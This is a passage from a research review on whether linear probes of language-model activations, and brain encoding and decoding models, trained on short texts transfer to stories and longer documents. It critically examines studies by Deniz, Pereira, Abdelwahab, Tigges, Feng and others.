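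The labels also need checking, especially if a language model produces them. Suppose two classes are equally large and the model mislabels a random 10% of each. A probe that ranks every text perfectly will have a measured AUROC of 0.90. Long texts are probably harder to label than short ones. If the error rate were 2% on sentences and 15% on documents, a perfect probe's measured AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.85. The reference probe's measured AUROC would be limited in the same way, so the representations would seem to have lost information. Comparing the labels with human labels for a sample of texts at each length would reveal the difference in error rates.

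In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, human annotators' counts also differed from each other, by 2.03 on average, so we shouldn't expect a probe to match a single annotator exactly.

Busigin and Pinter used a different kind of machine-made label, the similarity between a late activation for the split word and the one for the whole word. To check this label, they tested whether the model's top prediction for the next token was the same for both versions. The predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of words with the highest similarity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

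### Keeping the task the same

Short and long test sets often differ in task as well as length, and a change of task alone can make a probe perform much worse. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on seven datasets, and tested each probe on all seven. A language model labelled each answer by comparing it with the known one. The probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly poorly between those and biology questions or mathematics problems.

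Training on six datasets together did not solve the problem on the seventh. Neither did using a more complex nonlinear probe, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the test data, which should have inflated its results.

The thresholds also failed. When probes were trained on six datasets and applied to the seventh at their default threshold, they accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

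Most pairs of probes had weights with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar weights tended to transfer better. Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference in direction. This claim goes further than their evidence, because the correlation is 0.59, so similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even lower similarities among three sets of questions, at most 0.31 across five models. Low similarity is weak evidence without a transfer score, because probes with quite different weights can work equally well.

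If the mathematics answers are also much longer than the trivia answers, a researcher could mistake this effect of task for an effect of length. Separating the two requires short and long versions of each task. One pair of datasets suggests that task may matter more than length. Probes transferred well between TriviaQA, which the paper describes as questions with a passage to read, and Natural Questions, which it describes as plain general-knowledge questions.

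Piskorz and colleagues tested length and content separately with the same kind of probe. Coverage, the share of the model's answers that fall inside the probe's intervals, got only slightly worse when the length changed but much worse when the content changed. When they trained a probe on artificial series and tested it on real ones, such as airline passenger numbers, its 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the model's answers, compared with 88.5% for a probe trained on real series. They suspect the main reason is that values in the real data range from thousandths to trillions.

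## Brain-recording studies: from isolated words and sentences to stories

Deniz and colleagues came close to changing only the amount of context, because everything their volunteers read in the scanner came from the same set of stories. These were autobiographical talks from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Four people read the material one word at a time, in four conditions:

- Single words, picked at random from the stories.
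- Blocks of 114 words with related meanings. A block stays on one topic, as part of a story might, but has no grammar.
- Sentences in random order, with a median length of 13 words.
- Complete stories.

Each condition provided about half an hour of recordings for fitting a model. Each person read a further ten minutes of text twice to provide recordings for testing.

### Which voxels the models could predict

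The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for every voxel, reader and condition. Each model used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to predict the brain's response from features of the text. The meaning of each word was described by 985 numbers, one for how often it occurs together with each of 985 basic English words in a large collection of text. Another 29 features covered letters, word length and reading speed, so that a response to the look of a word would not count as a response to its meaning. Each feature appeared four times, delayed by about 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, which gave each model 4,056 weights.

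A voxel counted as semantically selective if the meaning features predicted its response to the test text significantly better than chance. The numbers of selective voxels were:

| Reader | Single words | Blocks | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 708 | 1,566 | 4,745 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2,581 | 7,355 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,786 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,757 |

Only the stories produced selective voxels in every reader. The single-topic blocks mostly did not produce them, so staying on one topic doesn't seem to be enough.

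### Using the short-text models on stories

To test transfer, the researchers used weights fitted on single words, blocks or sentences to predict responses to the test story. They compared these predictions with those of a model fitted on other stories. The published maps cover readers 1 and 2, the two with selective voxels for sentences.

The single-word model predicted responses to the story in only a few scattered voxels. The block model did little better, apart from a few voxels in the left temporal lobe. The sentence model predicted responses in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex on both sides of the brain, although in many voxels it was less accurate than the story model. In some areas, such as the right anterior temporal lobe, only the story model could predict certain voxels. The sentence model alone could predict some other scattered voxels, so the story model's accuracy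 is not a strict upper limit for the other models.

These failures can't be threshold failures. The researchers rescaled the features and responses in every run to zero mean and unit variance, which removes any shift that all the responses in a run share. They also scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and such a shift doesn't affect correlation. The sentence model must therefore have lost accuracy because its weights were wrong for stories.

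The weights could be wrong because the brain's tuning differs between sentences and stories, or because half an hour of sentences gave a poor estimate of tuning that is the same in both.

### Did the tuning change?

Deniz and colleagues compared the meaning weights for sentences with those for stories in voxels that were selective for both. The mean correlation was 0.344 in reader 1 and 0.316 in reader 2, with correlations for individual voxels ranging from about −0.3 to 0.8. They conclude that context changes semantic tuning.

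The two averages don't establish this, because two noisy estimates of the same weights would also differ. Suppose a voxel has identical tuning in both conditions, and the weights estimated from each half-hour of recordings correlate at 0.58 with the true ones. If the errors are independent, the two estimates will correlate at only 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34. Fitting two models on separate halves of the story data would show how much of the difference comes from estimation error, but the article's main text doesn't report this baseline. The error could easily be large, since each model estimates 4,056 weights from roughly 900 brain images, too few to determine the weights without the penalty.

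The layout of the differences is somewhat better evidence. In both readers, the main component of the change had opposite signs in the superior temporal sulcus and the angular gyrus. Five components accounted for 47% of the variation in reader 1 and 48% in reader 2. We wouldn't expect this much structure if each voxel's error were independent. However, neighbouring voxels share noise as well as tuning, and the content of the change differed between the readers. The main component ran from words about building and investing to words about interviewing and interrogation in reader 1, and from time and numbers to visualisation in reader 2. Deniz and colleagues suggest that this difference could be noise, or that the readers paid attention to different parts of the isolated sentences.

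The clearest sign of changed tuning would be a voxel where the sentence model predicts new sentences well but stories poorly, while the story model predicts stories well. The left superior temporal gyrus may contain such voxels. In reader 1, the sentence model predicted new sentences in part of this region, and only the story model predicted the story in some of its voxels, but these may not be the same voxels.

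### How much of the result is noise?

People might respond more consistently to a story than to a list of words, if only because they pay more attention to it. The story models would then look better even if the brain represented meaning in exactly the same way in both conditions, because no model can predict noise. Deniz and colleagues measured consistency with the test text that each person read twice. For two readings, their formula reduces to

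explainable variance = 1 − 2 × (variance around the average of the two readings) / (total variance)

This is 0 on average if the two responses are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical. The numbers of voxels with significantly reliable responses were:

| Reader | Single words | Blocks | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 324 | 4,225 | 7,622 |
| 2 | 1,198 | 1,613 | 11,697 | 8,062 |
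| 3 | 0 | 1,201 | 2,359 | 7,059 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7,251 | 2,931 |

Noise could explain the entire single-word result. Two of the four readers had no reliable voxels for single words, so the models had almost no reliable signal to fit. Their failure on stories is therefore very weak evidence about whether the brain represents words differently in stories.

The speed of the word lists probably contributed. A five-letter word stayed on the screen for 450 milliseconds and a brain image took about two seconds, so each image covered four or five unrelated words. Blood flow blurs the response over several more seconds, which mixes in even more words. The average meaning of so many random words hardly changes from one image to the next, whereas a story can stay on the same subject for a minute.

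Noise is a much weaker explanation for the gap between sentences and stories. Reader 2 had 45% more reliable voxels for sentences than for stories, but only about a third as many selective ones. Reader 4 had more than twice as many reliable voxels for sentences but no selective ones, compared with 1,757 for stories. Readers 1 and 3 had fewer voxels of both kinds for sentences, so noise could still explain their results.

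Even for readers 2 and 4, the argument is not airtight. A voxel may respond reliably to something other than meaning, and in all four readers the number of letters was the best predictor of responses to sentences. The response to meaning might be too weak to model in a voxel that responds very consistently to word length. The count for stories may also be too low, because people know what is coming when they read a story for the second time, and their brains may respond less. (The two tests don't fit together neatly in any case. Reader 3 had more selective voxels for stories than reliable ones.)

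The experiment provides good evidence that stories produce responses to meaning that half an hour of isolated sentences does not, and weaker evidence that the same voxels change what they respond to. It had only four participants, with transfer maps for two of them, and a single test story. Deniz and colleagues point out that each person is a complete replication, with separate data for fitting and testing. This strengthens the evidence for the main finding, which appeared in all four people, but not for the tuning changes, which differed between the only two people tested.

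### A decoder that transferred from concepts to sentences

*Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018) reports a far more encouraging result. A decoder trained on brain responses to 180 separate concepts recovered information about the meaning of sentences it had never been trained on.

Pereira and colleagues chose the concepts to cover as much of the vocabulary as possible. They represented about 30,000 words as vectors of 300 numbers using GloVe, a standard method based on which words occur together. They sorted the words into 200 groups, dropped 20 that were hard to interpret, and picked a representative word from each of the rest. Sixteen people then saw each word in three settings: in a short sentence, with a picture, and surrounded by five related words. The concepts were not truly isolated, because most words are ambiguous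 and the researchers therefore avoided showing them alone.

For each person, they averaged each concept's brain images over the three settings and selected the 5,000 most informative voxels. They then used a separate ridge regression to predict each of the 300 numbers from those voxels, so the decoder closely resembles a linear probe.

The sentences came from two further experiments, with eight and six people. They formed short passages of three or four sentences on subjects such as the accordion or bone fractures. To get a target vector for each sentence, the researchers simply averaged the vectors of its content words. The decoder's accuracy was:

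| Test | First sentence experiment | Second sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different topics | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pairs from different passages on one topic | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Pairs from the same passage | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Rank accuracy among all sentences | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Chance is 0.5 in every row, and each person's result was significantly above it in every test. The decoder could even tell apart two sentences about the accordion more often than not.

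### What the accuracy figures measure

In the pairwise tests, the decoder has to match two decoded vectors to two sentences. *Cross-view Brain Decoding* (2022) writes out this kind of scoring rule. If S₁ and S₂ are the vectors computed from the texts and D₁ and D₂ are the decoded ones, the pair is correct when

corr(S₁, D₁) + corr(S₂, D₂) > corr(S₁, D₂) + corr(S₂, D₁)

The correlations can be small. If the two correlations on the left are 0.15 and 0.10 and the two on the right are 0.05 and 0.12, the pair counts as correct because 0.25 is greater than 0.17, even though the second sentence's vector is slightly closer to the wrong decoded vector.

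Rank accuracy compares each decoded vector with every sentence in the experiment. If the correct sentence comes *r*th out of *n*, the score is

1 − (*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The first sentence experiment had 384 sentences, so a mean score of 0.76 places the correct sentence about 93rd on average. The second had 243 sentences, so a score of 0.79 corresponds to about 52nd place. Both results are clearly better than chance but far from decoding what a sentence means. This is partly because many of the sentences are about the same thing, so a decoded vector can be close to several of them.

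The test is also easier because the target is an average of content-word vectors, which is the same for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Similarly, the vector for "The soup was cold" is the same whether the previous sentence mentioned gazpacho or onion soup. The decoder never had to recover anything that depends on word order or earlier text, so its success indicates little more than that content words remain decodable in a sentence.

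Pereira and colleagues repeated the pairwise and rank tests with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network that processes the whole sentence, and got virtually the same results. Averaging is therefore not essential to the decoder's success. But if two quite different descriptions of a sentence score equally well, the test can't be used to determine which is closer to what the brain represents. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018), which uses an extension of the same sentence experiment, similarly argues that successful decoding doesn't establish what the brain's representations contain, how the brain computes them, or what it uses them for.

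### Why the two studies can both be right

Deniz and colleagues tested voxels one at a time, while Pereira and colleagues combined 5,000 of them. A decoder that combines voxels can keep working after changes that would make many single-voxel models fail. Suppose a decoder adds the responses of two voxels, and a concept presented in isolation raises each response by 1. If stories change the first response to −0.5 and leave the second at 1, the sum falls from 2 to 0.5 but is still positive. The decoder would be weaker but still work, even though an encoding model for the first voxel would fail completely.

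The brain does seem to have this kind of redundancy. The informative voxels were spread across several large brain networks. When Pereira and colleagues restricted the decoder to the language network, which has fewer than a tenth of the voxels, accuracy on pairs from different topics fell only from 0.81 to 0.75 in the first sentence experiment. With the visual network alone, it was 0.65.

The training data were also much better suited to the task. Each concept appeared 12 to 18 times, for three seconds each time, with a two-second gap between presentations. Scanning took three to five hours per person, compared with half an hour per condition in the experiment by Deniz and colleagues. The slow presentation kept unrelated words from blurring together, and the repetition averaged out much of the noise.

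Showing each concept in three settings may also have helped because averaging partly cancels whatever is specific to one setting, such as the response to a picture, while keeping the response to the concept. On new concepts, the decoder's pairwise accuracy was 0.77 with the averaged brain images and 0.73, 0.69 and 0.64 with the picture, sentence and related-word settings alone. The average also contains three times as many presentations, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data. The result still suggests putting each short training example for a linear probe in several different contexts, which would be easy to try.

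The two studies also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Deniz and colleagues found that models trained on sentences transferred to stories in many voxels. Transfer was worst from models trained on lists of single words shown rapidly, and Pereira and colleagues did not use such lists. However, the longest texts Pereira and colleagues used were passages of four sentences. They also report no decoder trained on sentences, so we don't know how much more a linear decoder could have recovered.

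### From stories to short phrases and back

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) started from long text instead. Three people listened to 20 hours of stories. The researchers ran the transcripts through language models and, for each voxel, fitted a regression that predicted that voxel's response from the language model's activations. Each regression is in effect a linear probe of the language model that predicts a brain response instead of a concept label.

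They then used these regressions to work out what each voxel responds to:

1. Apply the regression to a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and keep those with the highest predicted responses.
2. Have a language model summarise these phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation".
3. Have a language model write a new story in which each paragraph focuses on the summary for one voxel.
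4. Scan the same people as they read the story, and check whether each voxel responds more to its own paragraph than to the others.

The first step applies a probe trained on long text to isolated inputs, which most transfer tests don't do. If the scores for short phrases were meaningless, the summaries would be wrong and the new paragraphs would have no particular effect on their voxels.

Of the 51 voxels tested, 17 in each of three people, 41 responded more to their own paragraph. If the summaries had been useless, we would expect about half to do so. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations and was significant in each person. The researchers estimate that the largest achievable increase for most voxels is between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, so the summaries captured roughly 30% to 50% of what was possible.

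This is decent evidence that a direction learned from stories remains meaningful for phrases of a few words, though the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers chose voxels that their models predicted well, used only the highest-scoring phrases and filled whole paragraphs with the relevant concept. They never measured the brain's response to the isolated phrases. Generalising from stories to phrases also doesn't imply that a direction learned from phrases would work on stories, because a list of isolated phrases has almost none of the variation in context found in 20 hours of stories.

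The method also revealed concepts that are confounded in natural stories. At first, three brain regions known to respond to places each responded to paragraphs meant for the other two. Location names and directions tend to occur in the same passages, so the researchers wrote new stories that included one and excluded the other. In the person they tested, location names drove one region more than the other two. A second region responded selectively to text about unappetising food, a surprising result for an area associated with places. The attempt failed for the third region, because text about spatial positions and directions still drove all three.

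A probe trained on long natural text can therefore also learn a direction that mixes two concepts. Concepts that nearly always occur together in stories are as hard to separate as "true" and "expected" are in a set of plain factual questions.

### Features that change with context

The changed tuning that Deniz and colleagues report could also arise because their model gives a word the same 985 numbers wherever it occurs. For example, a voxel that responds to anything about rivers will respond to "bank" in a story about a fishing trip, but probably not in a list of random words. The fitted weights would differ between the two conditions, even though the voxel responds to rivers in both, because the features can't represent the change in the word's meaning.

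Features from a language model can represent how context affects a word's meaning, because the activation for "bank" depends on the words before it. Jain and Huth found that such features predicted brain responses to language significantly better than fixed word vectors in nearly every brain area. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that their features do not capture this effect of context, and suggest using models that do.

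The conference abstract *Investigating semantic representations with varying context during language comprehension* (Negi and Deniz, 2024) compared fixed word vectors with language-model features across four conditions with different amounts of context. In its preliminary results, both predicted brain responses better when the text had more context, and the difference between them was also larger.

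In the second abstract, *Context Affects Model-to-Brain Alignment in Language Comprehension* (Negi and Deniz, 2025), the language model BERT received 0, 5, 10 or 20 tokens of preceding text. For isolated words, fixed word vectors matched brain activity better than BERT's features did at every length except 0. For sentences and stories, BERT's middle and late layers did better than the fixed vectors when the model received any preceding text. In some voxels, mainly in the frontal cortex, the best length rose from 5 or 10 tokens for sentences to 20 for stories.

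The result for isolated words makes sense if the brain mostly ignores the unrelated preceding words. BERT incorporates those words into its activations, which makes the features worse. A probe trained on lists of unrelated words could have a similar problem, since each activation would include traces of previous words that are irrelevant to the label.

It is less clear how much preceding text is useful beyond 20 tokens. *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context* (2025), using recordings of 219 people listening to stories, reports that language models predict brain activity well only with windows of up to a few dozen words. But Proietti and Toneva (2025) found that the match appeared to strengthen with longer inputs. The useful length may also differ between the brain's hemispheres. In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, Pasquiou,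 Lakretz and colleagues (2023) limited a version of GPT-2 to 5, 15 or 45 words of context and fitted its features to recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The right hemisphere was sensitive to longer contexts than the left. A poster by Negi, Gong and Deniz, *Semantic Representations with Varying Context During Language Comprehension*, reports a similar difference for the four reading conditions.

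These results don't show whether the tuning changed. Negi and Deniz fitted a new model for every condition, and the abstracts report no test of a sentence model on stories. It would help to repeat the transfer test of Deniz and colleagues with language-model features. If sentence models then predicted stories as well as story models did, the earlier failures would have come from the fixed word vectors. If they predicted new sentences well but still failed on stories, a real change in tuning would be more likely.

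### Precedents in vision

Vision researchers met the same problem earlier in recordings from single neurons, which don't blur activity over time as fMRI does. David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake macaques. They showed the animals moving gratings (a standard artificial stimulus) and stimuli with the statistics of natural vision. Models fitted to the two kinds of stimuli gave different receptive fields, which describe what a neuron responds to.

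Deniz and colleagues cite this result along with a 2005 paper by Touryan and others on natural images. In related work, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) identified the visual features that neurons respond to, then measured how sensitive the neurons were to those features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells, which respond nonlinearly to a feature, were much more sensitive in natural images than in random patterns, but simple cells, whose responses are closer to a weighted sum of the image, were not.

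So the effect of context can depend on how much processing has already happened. In language models, Busigin and Pinter's word probe similarly transferred well at an early layer and much worse at deeper ones. The resemblance is loose, though, because a visual neuron and a language model layer have little else in common.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Artificial networks have no measurement noise. Running the same model on the same text twice gives identical activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The most likely reason the single-word models failed in the brain is that the recordings contained too little signal. That can't explain why a probe fails on a document, but changed tuning still could.

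The variation that a document adds along a probe's direction can still hide a concept, much as noise would. But because this variation comes from the text, a researcher can identify its source and test whether different probe weights would cancel it. With fMRI, no model of the text can predict most of the variation in the response between two readings of the same text.

Networks also make it easier to rule out the other explanations. A network's activations aren't affected by boredom with word lists or by having processed the same story earlier in the day. Researchers can test a probe on thousands of documents, whereas Deniz and colleagues had one test story. Researchers can also read the activation at a single token, while each fMRI image mixes responses to several words.

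Evidence about individual voxels doesn't directly show how probes will behave. In a network, the closest equivalent of an encoding model would be a regression that predicts one number in the activation from a word's features. A probe combines all the numbers, as the decoder of Pereira and colleagues combined thousands of voxels, so it may keep working when many of the numbers change. Their positive result is therefore more relevant to probes than the evidence about individual voxels, although it covers only short passages and targets that ignore context.

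One problem from the brain studies remains even with noiseless activations, because a probe's weights still depend on which examples are in the training set, especially when there are only 80. This alone could produce a low cosine similarity between a short-text probe and a long-text probe. A researcher can measure the effect by training two probes on separate halves of the short texts and comparing them. A similarity of 0.35 between the short-text and long-text probes is strong evidence that they learned different directions if the two half-set probes have a similarity of 0.95, but hardly any evidence if those two have a similarity of 0.4.

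## Probes trained on sentences and run over stories and documents

Linear probes trained on isolated sentences can track some concepts through a story, at least on average. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on texts of one to three sentences, then ran them word by word over 32-sentence stories. There is much less evidence that probes can track meanings that depend on earlier text, such as who owns what or whether a remark is ironic.

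### Tracking four concepts through generated stories

The researchers used short passages from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text that implied the concept and an unrelated one with a similar sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". The researchers removed pairs that named the concept or used a close synonym, and had GPT-4o label the texts again. Its labels were 92% to 98% accurate, depending on the concept, on a sample that people had also labelled.

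The main probes read the activation at the last token of each text. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, they classified 90% to 96% of new isolated texts correctly.

For the transfer test, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories per concept. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs, with one sentence linking each paragraph to the next. Only these two linking sentences, the 11th and 22nd, imply the concept. The researchers left the probes' weights and 0.5 threshold unchanged, and scored each word using the activation at its last token.

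In Llama-3-8B, the average ambition score rose above 0.5 in the joining sentences and fell below 0.5 in the paragraphs. Abdelwahab and colleagues report similar trends for the other concepts and for six other models. This is decent evidence that the direction and the threshold both still work at least partly in a story of this length.

An average over 50 stories can hide many errors, though. An average of 0.6 in a joining sentence could come from 30 stories at 0.9 and 20 at 0.15, and the probe would then miss the concept in 40% of stories. The paper also plots the distribution of scores in each part of the story, but it gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC, and it doesn't include a probe trained on stories for comparison.

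Even a small false-alarm rate would matter here because 30 of the 32 sentences are negative. If the ambition probe gave each sentence one score and kept the 91% accuracy it has on isolated texts, with equal error rates for both classes, it would produce an average of 1.8 correct flags and 0.09 × 30 = 2.7 false ones in a typical story.

The researchers also used the story scores to choose the layer that tracked each concept best. In Llama-3-8B this was layer 13 for ambition, 31 for investigation, 7 for democracy and 10 for envy. Someone with only isolated texts might have picked a layer that tracks the concept less well in stories, because accuracy on those texts at layers 15 and 32 differed by at most two percentage points for every concept.

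### How quickly the scores rise and fall

The published curves don't give the timing precisely, because the researchers smoothed them with a ten-word moving average, which turns a sudden jump into a ten-word ramp. They also averaged over stories in which the revealing word comes at different points in the sentence. In the one passage the paper shows word by word, the ambition score rises above 0.5 when the new words imply ambition and falls below it once the text moves on. Any carry-over therefore seems short compared with a ten-sentence paragraph, but the paper doesn't report how many words it lasts.

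Scores varied more at the start of sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues attribute this to a sentence's meaning being unclear at that point and to how they aligned sentences of different lengths. It may also be because the probes were trained only on the last token of a text, usually a punctuation mark, but were then used to score every word of the story. Scores at full stops would be a fairer test of transfer.

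The researchers also tried a running average of all activations since the start of the story, with probes trained on averages. This lost the pattern completely, as we should expect. A linear probe's raw score is a weighted sum, so the score of an average activation is the average of the token scores. Suppose the joining sentences score +4, all other sentences score −1, and every sentence has the same length. If ten other sentences come before the first joining sentence, the running average at its end is (4 − 10) / 11, or about −0.5, so the probe classifies the concept as absent. The same happens at the second joining sentence. An average over the current sentence alone would be +4.

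### Is a lingering score an error?

Suppose the ambition score stays at 0.7 for one sentence after a joining sentence. This is a false positive under the paper's labels, but GPT-4o labelled each sentence without seeing the rest of the story, so the label can't show whether the sentence still concerns ambition in context.

Take the sentence "She stayed at her desk until midnight." It could follow any of these openings:

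- **Ambition:** "Nadia wanted to be the firm's youngest partner."
- **Flood:** "A flood had closed every road, and Nadia was stuck at work."
- **Brother:** "Nadia's brother wanted to be the firm's youngest partner. A flood had closed every road, and Nadia was stuck at work."

The sentence expresses ambition only when it follows the first opening. The table gives invented scores at the end of the sentence for three kinds of probe, with a threshold of 0.5.

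| Opening | Ambition in the sentence? | Probe that detects the sentence's own words | Probe with leftovers from earlier words | Probe that follows the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flood | No | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Brother | No | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A probe that detects only the sentence's own words can't be right in all three cases, whatever its threshold. The other two probes agree on the first two openings and differ only on the one with the brother. A lingering score correctly reflects the story if it depends on whose ambition it was, but is an error if any recent mention of ambition produces it.

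A fast fall in the score can be an error for the same reason. GPT-4o was told to make each joining sentence lead logically into the next paragraph, so some of the sentences that follow may show a character acting on the ambition just introduced. Labels from people who had read the story up to that point would settle whether they do. How quickly the score should fall also depends on the probe's use. A monitor needs a fast fall to locate the relevant sentence, but not to detect a character's continuing plan.

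If a concept's presence in a sentence depends on the surrounding paragraph, a probe's score should change between the isolated sentence and the document. A transfer test that rewards equal scores would penalise a probe for correctly registering that change. Irony is an extreme case. "What a hard worker" is praise on its own but an insult after a paragraph in which Nadia slept at her desk all afternoon, so a good sentiment probe's score would have to change sign.

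### Concepts that single words signal

The four concepts in the story experiment depend surprisingly little on context. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained an ambition probe on the average activation at layer 0, before the network has combined any tokens. This average reflects only which tokens are in the text and how often they appear, yet the probe was 87% accurate on isolated texts. Vocabulary alone is therefore usually enough to classify a text for ambition, even without words such as "ambitious" and "aspire".

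The researchers argue that the stories show the need for more than word counts, because the running average failed there, but this doesn't follow. The running average they plot for Llama-3-8B comes from layer 13, where the activations already include context, and it failed because unrelated sentences diluted it. The fair comparison would average the layer-0 vectors over each sentence separately. In Llama these vectors are the same wherever a word occurs, so a sentence would get the same score alone and in a story. For concepts that words signal this strongly, such a classifier might work nearly as well as a probe.

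Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction from a few dozen adjectives in a film-review template, then used it to score GPT-2 small's first-layer activations on tokens from web pages. They sampled tokens from the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment, given some of the surrounding text. The direction's classification matched GPT-4's for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on how the researchers had fitted the direction. This shows transfer to natural text, but only for the most extreme scores. The test doesn't measure how many emotional words the direction missed, and the model can have done little to combine words by its first layer.

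A harder test gave weaker results. The researchers swapped the value along the sentiment direction between a positive and a negative text, and checked whether Pythia-1.4B's output switched. With a difference-of-means direction from the template, it switched in 82% of template reviews but only 17% of phrases from real film reviews. With a direction trained to change the output, the figures were 100% and 54%. These figures measure effects on the output rather than probe accuracy, and a probe can detect sentiment along a direction that has little effect on the output. They do suggest that a template captures only part of what the model uses in real reviews. The real reviews were only one sentence long, so the test did not cover long contexts.

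The best place to read sentiment also changes as a text gets longer. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B short stories such as "John loves parties. Mark hates parties", followed by an invitation to a gala, and had it predict how John feels. They then inserted irrelevant text after each preference and compared the influence of the full stop with that of the words before it:

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Influence of full stop ÷ influence of phrase |
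|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stop mattered more than the words "loves parties". If this trend continues over longer distances, a probe trained on emotional adjectives would increasingly read the wrong tokens, at least for predicting what the model will do next. A probe trained at the ends of sentences would be more suitable.

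Tigges and colleagues also wondered whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the largest shared part of several. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this question by separating a shared direction from parts that vary with how the sentiment is used. If the varying parts are large, a probe trained on one kind of text will miss some of the sentiment in other kinds, even if context causes no other problems.

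### Emotion across datasets

More recent evidence is encouraging about whether emotion directions generalise across collections of text, but less encouraging about where to read them. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) extracts directions for six emotions from several collections, including tweets, dialogues and descriptions of events. It reports that directions from different collections have high cosine similarity and can be interchanged with minimal loss of accuracy.

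This is good evidence of transfer across subject matter and style, but not across length, because none of the collections consists of long documents. The test also can't detect a threshold failure because, like AUROC, it only measures whether the text with the emotion scores higher than the other text in a pair.

In a separate experiment, Maheswaran and Desarkar trained new probes on the last token under different prompts. The best accuracy at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B was:

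| Prompt | Tweets | Descriptions of events |
|---|---|---|
| Text without an instruction | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Short instruction to identify the emotion | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Longer instruction with the same purpose | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 0.78 | 0.82 |

A linear probe at the last token found it much harder to detect a tweet's emotion without an instruction than with a short one. A longer instruction removed almost all the benefit of the short one. Length alone can't explain this, since the prompt with worked examples was about as long. A separate probe was trained for each prompt, so the low figures can't be due to weights learned from a different prompt.

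Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted their directions using prompts that drew attention to emotion. Documents don't normally come with an instruction to identify the writer's emotion, so these directions might do considerably worse at the end of a sentence in a novel. A researcher could check this by training the probe on sentences without any instruction and scoring them in the same way.

### Who has what

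A probe can detect that a text mentions Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru without detecting who lives where. "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos" contain the same words, so any score based on word counts is the same for both. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a method that recovers which person is paired with which country from a model's activations.

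The texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method first uses linear probes to find the relevant words. The country probe, for example, has a direction for each country, equal to the mean activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country with the highest score, or none if every score is below a threshold.

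Matching a country to a person requires a different calculation. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activation for "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector that marks which person the text is describing. The activation for "Laos" contains a corresponding marker. To find the directions that hold these markers, the researchers did the following:

1. They changed the activations so that the markers for the two people became the same. The model could then only guess who lived where, with a probability of 0.5 for the correct answer.
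2. They considered small changes to a name's activation and a country's activation, along every possible pair of directions.
3. They used derivatives to calculate which pairs of changes would raise the probability of the correct answer most, and kept the 50 strongest directions.

The method scores the match between a name and a country by multiplying numbers from one activation by numbers from the other and taking a weighted sum of the products. This calculation goes beyond an ordinary linear probe. The method then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the best match.

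The researchers fitted the word probes on six-sentence templates, then tested the whole method on stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. Exact match is the share of texts for which the method recovers all six facts and no others. Overlap is the number of facts in both the correct and recovered sets divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over texts.

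| Text | Exact match: probes | Exact match: asking the model | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In stories where the method makes errors, it still gets most of the facts right on average. The 55% of stories with an exact match have an overlap of 1, so for the mean overlap to be 0.90, the others must average (0.90 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.78. That usually means one or two errors among six facts. The stories also use pronouns. One begins with Carol in the Italian countryside and later says that "she" is fond of red apples, so the method has to link the apples to a name in an earlier sentence.

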